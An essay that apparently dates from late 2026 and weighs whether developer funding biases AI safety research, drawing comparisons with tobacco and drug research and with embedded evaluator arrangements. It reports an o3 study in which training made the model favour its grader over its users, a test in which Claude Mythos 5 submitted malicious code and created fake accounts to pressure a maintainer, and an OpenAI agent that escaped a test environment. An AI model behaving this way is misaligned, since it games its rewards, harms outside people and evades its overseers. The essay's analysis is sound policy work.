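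The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often, which suggests that the training itself had taught the model to seek the grader's approval.

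This result is awkward for OpenAI because the problem lies in a method the whole industry uses. But it concerns an older model without its safety training, so publishing it probably did the company little harm. Apollo had a grant from the AI Safety Fund and access to OpenAI's models, and it still published the result.

In a July 2026 test, the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access and switched off its cybersecurity safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. In October Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, which called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

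The assessment is frank, but Anthropic could not have kept the incident secret on its own, because a government body had run the test and published its own investigation the same month. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face also had an outside victim. The study with Apollo is better evidence of voluntary openness, since OpenAI could probably have kept that result private.

### No study of conclusions yet

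No published study appears to have compared the conclusions of developer-funded AI safety research with those of other safety research, so the field has no risk ratio like those for research on drugs, meat or passive smoking. The few published results that embarrassed developers can't be used to estimate one, because nobody knows how many other results stayed private.

The closest studies do not test whether AI developers' funding skews outside safety research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) uses funding statements and authors' employers to compare how papers cite one another, but does not examine whether the papers favour their sponsors. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) covers conflicts of interest in language technology research, but its evidence that they skew findings comes from medicine and nutrition. *Mapping Technical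 Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) analyses which kinds of safety work companies have reason to do themselves.

A comparison would be difficult because researchers would have to decide which conclusions suit a developer. A paper showing that a model deceives its users could hurt sales, but it could also make the developer look careful or help it argue for rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Many safety papers propose a new technique and draw no conclusion about any product.

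Tests of what models can do are easier to compare because developers benefit from high scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites research showing that outside evaluators often get substantially lower scores than developers report, partly because developers prompt their models in non-standard ways. It also describes FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems whose development OpenAI funded. The mathematicians who contributed did not know that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. The arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. The mathematicians therefore had no chance to decide whether to write problems for a company whose models would be tested on them. OpenAI's access does not prove that it used the solutions to improve the score.

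## Does the comparison with tobacco hold for AI safety funding?

Nobody has measured whether developers' money changes the conclusions of AI safety research, so people who expect it to must argue from other industries. *The Grey Hoodie Project* makes the general claim that industry funding "warps academia regardless of intentionality". Applied to frontier AI developers, the argument has four premises:

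1. Developers profit from some findings about their models more than from others.
2. Outside researchers depend on developers for money, access or careers.
3. In earlier industries where both of these were true, findings or research agendas shifted towards the companies, even without bad intent.
4. Present safeguards do not prevent this.

If all four are true, we should expect safety research to favor the developers, either in its results or in its choice of questions. Such a tendency across the field would not show that any particular paper is wrong.

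### Two kinds of study for one sponsor

Suppose a developer is about to release a model and pays for two kinds of study. One tests whether the model misbehaves when it works unsupervised for days. If it does, the developer will have to delay the release. The other tests whether people can strip the safeguards from models that rivals give away. If they can, legislators may impose rules that those rivals will struggle to meet. All the researchers are honest and both questions matter, but the developer would lose money if the first kind of study found a problem and could gain if the second did.

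Now suppose the developer funds ten studies of its own model and ten of its rivals' models, and five in each group find danger. It promptly publishes all ten studies of its rivals' models and the five that found its own model safe. It asks for extra checks, which are easy to justify, on the five that found danger in its own model and would delay its release, and only two of them come out in time. Legislators then see 17 studies, of which seven (41%) found danger, compared with half of all 20. The overall difference is small, but only two of the seven published studies of the developer's own model (29%) found danger, compared with five of ten for its rivals' models. Someone who checked only whether the developer published alarming results would miss most of the problem.

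A developer's reaction may also depend on whether it can fix what researchers find. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that asbestos companies were among the first to notice lung damage, since their own employees fell ill, but kept quiet because the discovery had "no profit-preserving remedy". A developer loses little by publishing a fault that it can fix with a week of retraining, but has much more reason to keep quiet about one that it can deal with only by waiting.

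### Companies that warn about their own products

Tobacco companies told smokers that cigarettes did not harm their health, while AI developers often say their products could be catastrophic. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a developer show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

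These warnings are a serious objection to the idea that developers profit only from reassurance, but a general warning hurts a company less than a finding about a model it is about to sell. OpenAI wants shared limits so that cautious companies do not fall behind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Fortune (2026) reported that Brockman has also been a major donor to Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry. He may sincerely want safeguards and still dislike particular laws, but his donations make it harder to know which rules OpenAI would accept.

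OpenAI's actions are better evidence of its priorities than its proposal. In September, the company paused work on its strongest models because one of its AI agents had broken out of a test environment. It says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Only OpenAI knows how large it was, but a company that cared only about speed would not have paused.

Safety research can also make a product better. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but share safety information. Customers don't want an AI agent that deletes their files or lies about its work, so developers have good commercial reasons to fund honest research on those problems. They have less reason to fund research on harms to people who are not their customers, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI, or on whether a company should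 release a model.

According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AI companies' own research concentrates on alignment and testing before release, and pays less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. This may reflect the companies' interests, but it could also be a sensible division of labour, since company staff can study unreleased models and most outsiders can't.

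### Would the money play the danger down or exaggerate it?

Critics who distrust developers disagree about which conclusions developers would want from research. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of rogue AI impress investors, and that the companies' damage to the environment is the greater threat. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, likewise sees extinction warnings as advertisements for the technology's power. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, complains that talk of extinction pushes aside existing dangers, such as military AI that helps kill people. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years.

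Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that people with no AI products to sell are just as worried about AI. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Alexander also shows that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed.

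This is strong evidence that Amodei means what he says, but weaker evidence that OpenAI's leaders do. Alexander quotes a *New Yorker* account in which a policy adviser at OpenAI proposed in 2017 that AI companies form a coalition to avoid a dangerous race. As the adviser remembers it, Brockman kept asking how OpenAI would raise more money and win. The academics in the survey may not be independent of the industry either, since about half the computer science professors whose funding Abdalla and Abdalla could trace had taken money from technology companies.

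Funders can be sincere and still bias research. A developer whose leaders fear that AI will escape human control will tend to fund researchers who share that fear. This process, called industrial selection, could expand research on that risk at the expense of others without anyone lying.

Both groups of critics could be right, because a company can gain by exaggerating what AI will eventually do while playing down what its current model has done. But if critics call every reassuring result biased and every alarming one marketing, no evidence could prove them wrong. To make their argument testable, they would need to say in advance which findings benefit a developer, and count findings about its own unreleased models separately from warnings about AI in general.

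### Other funders, but few other ways in

Philanthropists give far more money to AI safety research than developers do, and governments give grants too, so it is easy to overstate how much researchers depend on developers' money. Researchers can also study freely downloadable models without anyone's permission.

Access is harder to replace. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) explains that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe the models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Some researchers have therefore called for a "safe harbour", a promise that companies will not punish good-faith testing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) adds that the developer sets the terms whether it pays outside evaluators or only invites them.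 Some developers have reportedly given evaluators too little time to reach a confident judgment.

Careers can also tie researchers to developers. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report relayed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire studies the inner workings of AI models and is now one of OpenAI's outside assessors. It reportedly turned the offer down, which counts in its favour. But other evaluators may hope that a developer will hire them or buy their company, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that many experts already own shares in a developer.

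Even a small sponsor can have some power over an institution. *The Grey Hoodie Project* describes how Imperial Tobacco stopped funding an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after law students helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. The university could survive without the money, but losing it might have made later students more hesitant to take similar action.

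### What can tobacco predict about an unsettled science?

Tobacco companies denied a harm that their own scientists had good evidence for. The evidence about AI is much less settled. Alexander reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, puts the chance that it destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, puts the chance that it kills everyone at about 80%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer who now runs an AI company, is not worried. So a developer that funds an optimistic researcher is not denying an established fact.

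This makes tobacco a poor basis for accusing AI developers of deceit, but it doesn't make bias less likely, because industrial selection depends on honest disagreement about methods. The heart-rhythm drugs of the 1980s are a closer precedent, because the harm was still unknown and researchers disagreed about how to measure success. AI safety researchers also disagree about what to measure. One team might stage a situation in which a model could deceive its user and count how often it does, while another counts only harm in ordinary use. Developers could change what the field believes by funding much more of one kind of work, though it isn't obvious which kind they would prefer.

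Errors in AI safety research could also last longer than they did in cardiology, where a government trial eventually settled the question. Nobody can safely run a trial to see whether advanced AI escapes human control, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, which takes more judgment to interpret.

The likely size of the effect is also uncertain. The funding effect was modest in drug trials and research on whole grains, and most of the large ratios came from reviews. If AI safety follows the same pattern, developers' money should have a modest effect on standard tests with fixed scoring. It could have a larger effect on forecasts and on judgments about whether a model is safe enough to release.

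### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. By mid-October, Anthropic had started giving the non-profit METR the kind of access employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish its results, and that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

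On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, explains its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Matter | What Transluce can do | What OpenAI controls |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Work without a fee, so it has no income to lose | Computing power, equipment and workspace, which it provides |
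| Staff | Put forward its own people | Approval of each person |
| Access | Spend six weeks studying a handful of models and OpenAI's own alignment tests | Every request for more access |
| Publication | Write the report, and say which requests OpenAI declined | Requests to remove confidential information, and a ban on publishing results about internal-only models |

The ban on results about internal-only models matters most, because a developer's most capable models are often unreleased. Transluce can send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it has a conflict of interest too.

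Under terms Apollo Research negotiated, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But it can explain publicly how such restrictions limited its work, a right that Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential.

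Less than three weeks later, Apollo complained about its access. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. According to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026), the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding. The two sides may yet resolve the dispute, and it is a good sign that Apollo could complain openly. But an outside assessment is a weak safeguard if the company being assessed can decide the scope.

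The Health Effects Institute had two sponsors with opposed interests, and its researchers could measure polluted air without a carmaker's permission. The UK's Alignment Project is closer to this arrangement because it has several backers and a government body runs it, but its grants do not entitle researchers to see unreleased models.

New laws may help with some of this. Kalkar and colleagues describe an Illinois law that will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. These audits concern catastrophic risks, so they will do little for research on jobs or everyday harm. A California law sets standards for organisations that verify AI systems, but does not require developers to use one.

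### How well each part of the comparison holds

| Distortion | Strength of the comparison | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of known harm | Weak | Developers warn of danger, and experts still disagree about much of it |
| Access control | Strong, though social media is a closer match than tobacco | Developers decide who can study unreleased models |
| Selective publication | Strong for in-house research | Companies decide what to release, though few people have documented suppressed findings |
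| Distraction research | Weak as an account of a deliberate plan | Developers fund outside work on dangers in their own kind of product, but some other topics get little attention |
| Industrial selection | Plausible but untested | Researchers' methods differ and funders choose among them, but nobody has tracked the results |
| Design bias | Untested | Developers influence the scope of some tests, but nobody has compared those tests with independently designed ones |
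| Funding effect on conclusions | Untested | Nobody has compared developer-funded safety research with the rest |

### The case for refusing the money

*The Grey Hoodie Project* favours sequestration over disclosure because disclosure only tells people that a conflict of interest exists. This argument is most persuasive for organisations whose job is to judge developers. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes an international body to watch for AI systems that escape human control, funded mostly by philanthropists with no ties to developers. It also warns that foundations close to a government can influence such a body in other ways.

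The field as a whole would lose fairly little money if researchers refused developers' grants, because developers provide a small share of its funding. Pointing to other funders as evidence that researchers are independent therefore also weakens the justification for taking those grants. A developer can benefit from a grant without influencing any results. The Council for Tobacco Research, for example, benefited from listing famous universities among its recipients.

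Refusing developers' money may leave a small group with no other funding, and some of the philanthropists who could replace developers own shares in AI companies. It also doesn't solve the problem of access. If every cautious researcher stayed away, developers would still work with outsiders, but only less cautious ones, which would itself be a form of selection.

### The case for taking it under conditions

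People who accept developers' support can reply that some of the most important questions concern models that only developers have. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* thought companies doing risky research should become more academic, which would be hard if academics refused to work with them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that collaboration helps academics' findings reach products.

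Several proposals set minimum terms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose their conflicts of interest and refuse any payment that depends on the outcome. It considers a ban on everyone with past ties to a developer impractical because so many qualified people have such ties. *Frontier AI Auditing* would bar the person leading an audit from directly owning shares in the audited company, and would gradually end direct payment by audited companies.

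Those terms deal with pressure on a single evaluation, but earlier industries also shaped research by choosing whom to fund and when to stop. A developer could address this by letting an independent body pick the researchers and committing the whole budget before anyone sees a result. Under such a commitment, the sugar industry could not have dropped Project 259 shortly before the end. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also propose that journal editors ask whether company scientists saw the results before deciding to go ahead with a joint study.

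The conditions should depend on what the research is for. A university team that invents a way to monitor AI agents can reasonably accept a developer's computing credits on these terms, because other scientists can test whether the method works. An organisation that decides whether a model is safe to sell needs more independence from the developer, because few outsiders can check its judgment. It should take no money directly from the developer, and it needs a legal right to the access that Transluce and Apollo now have to negotiate.
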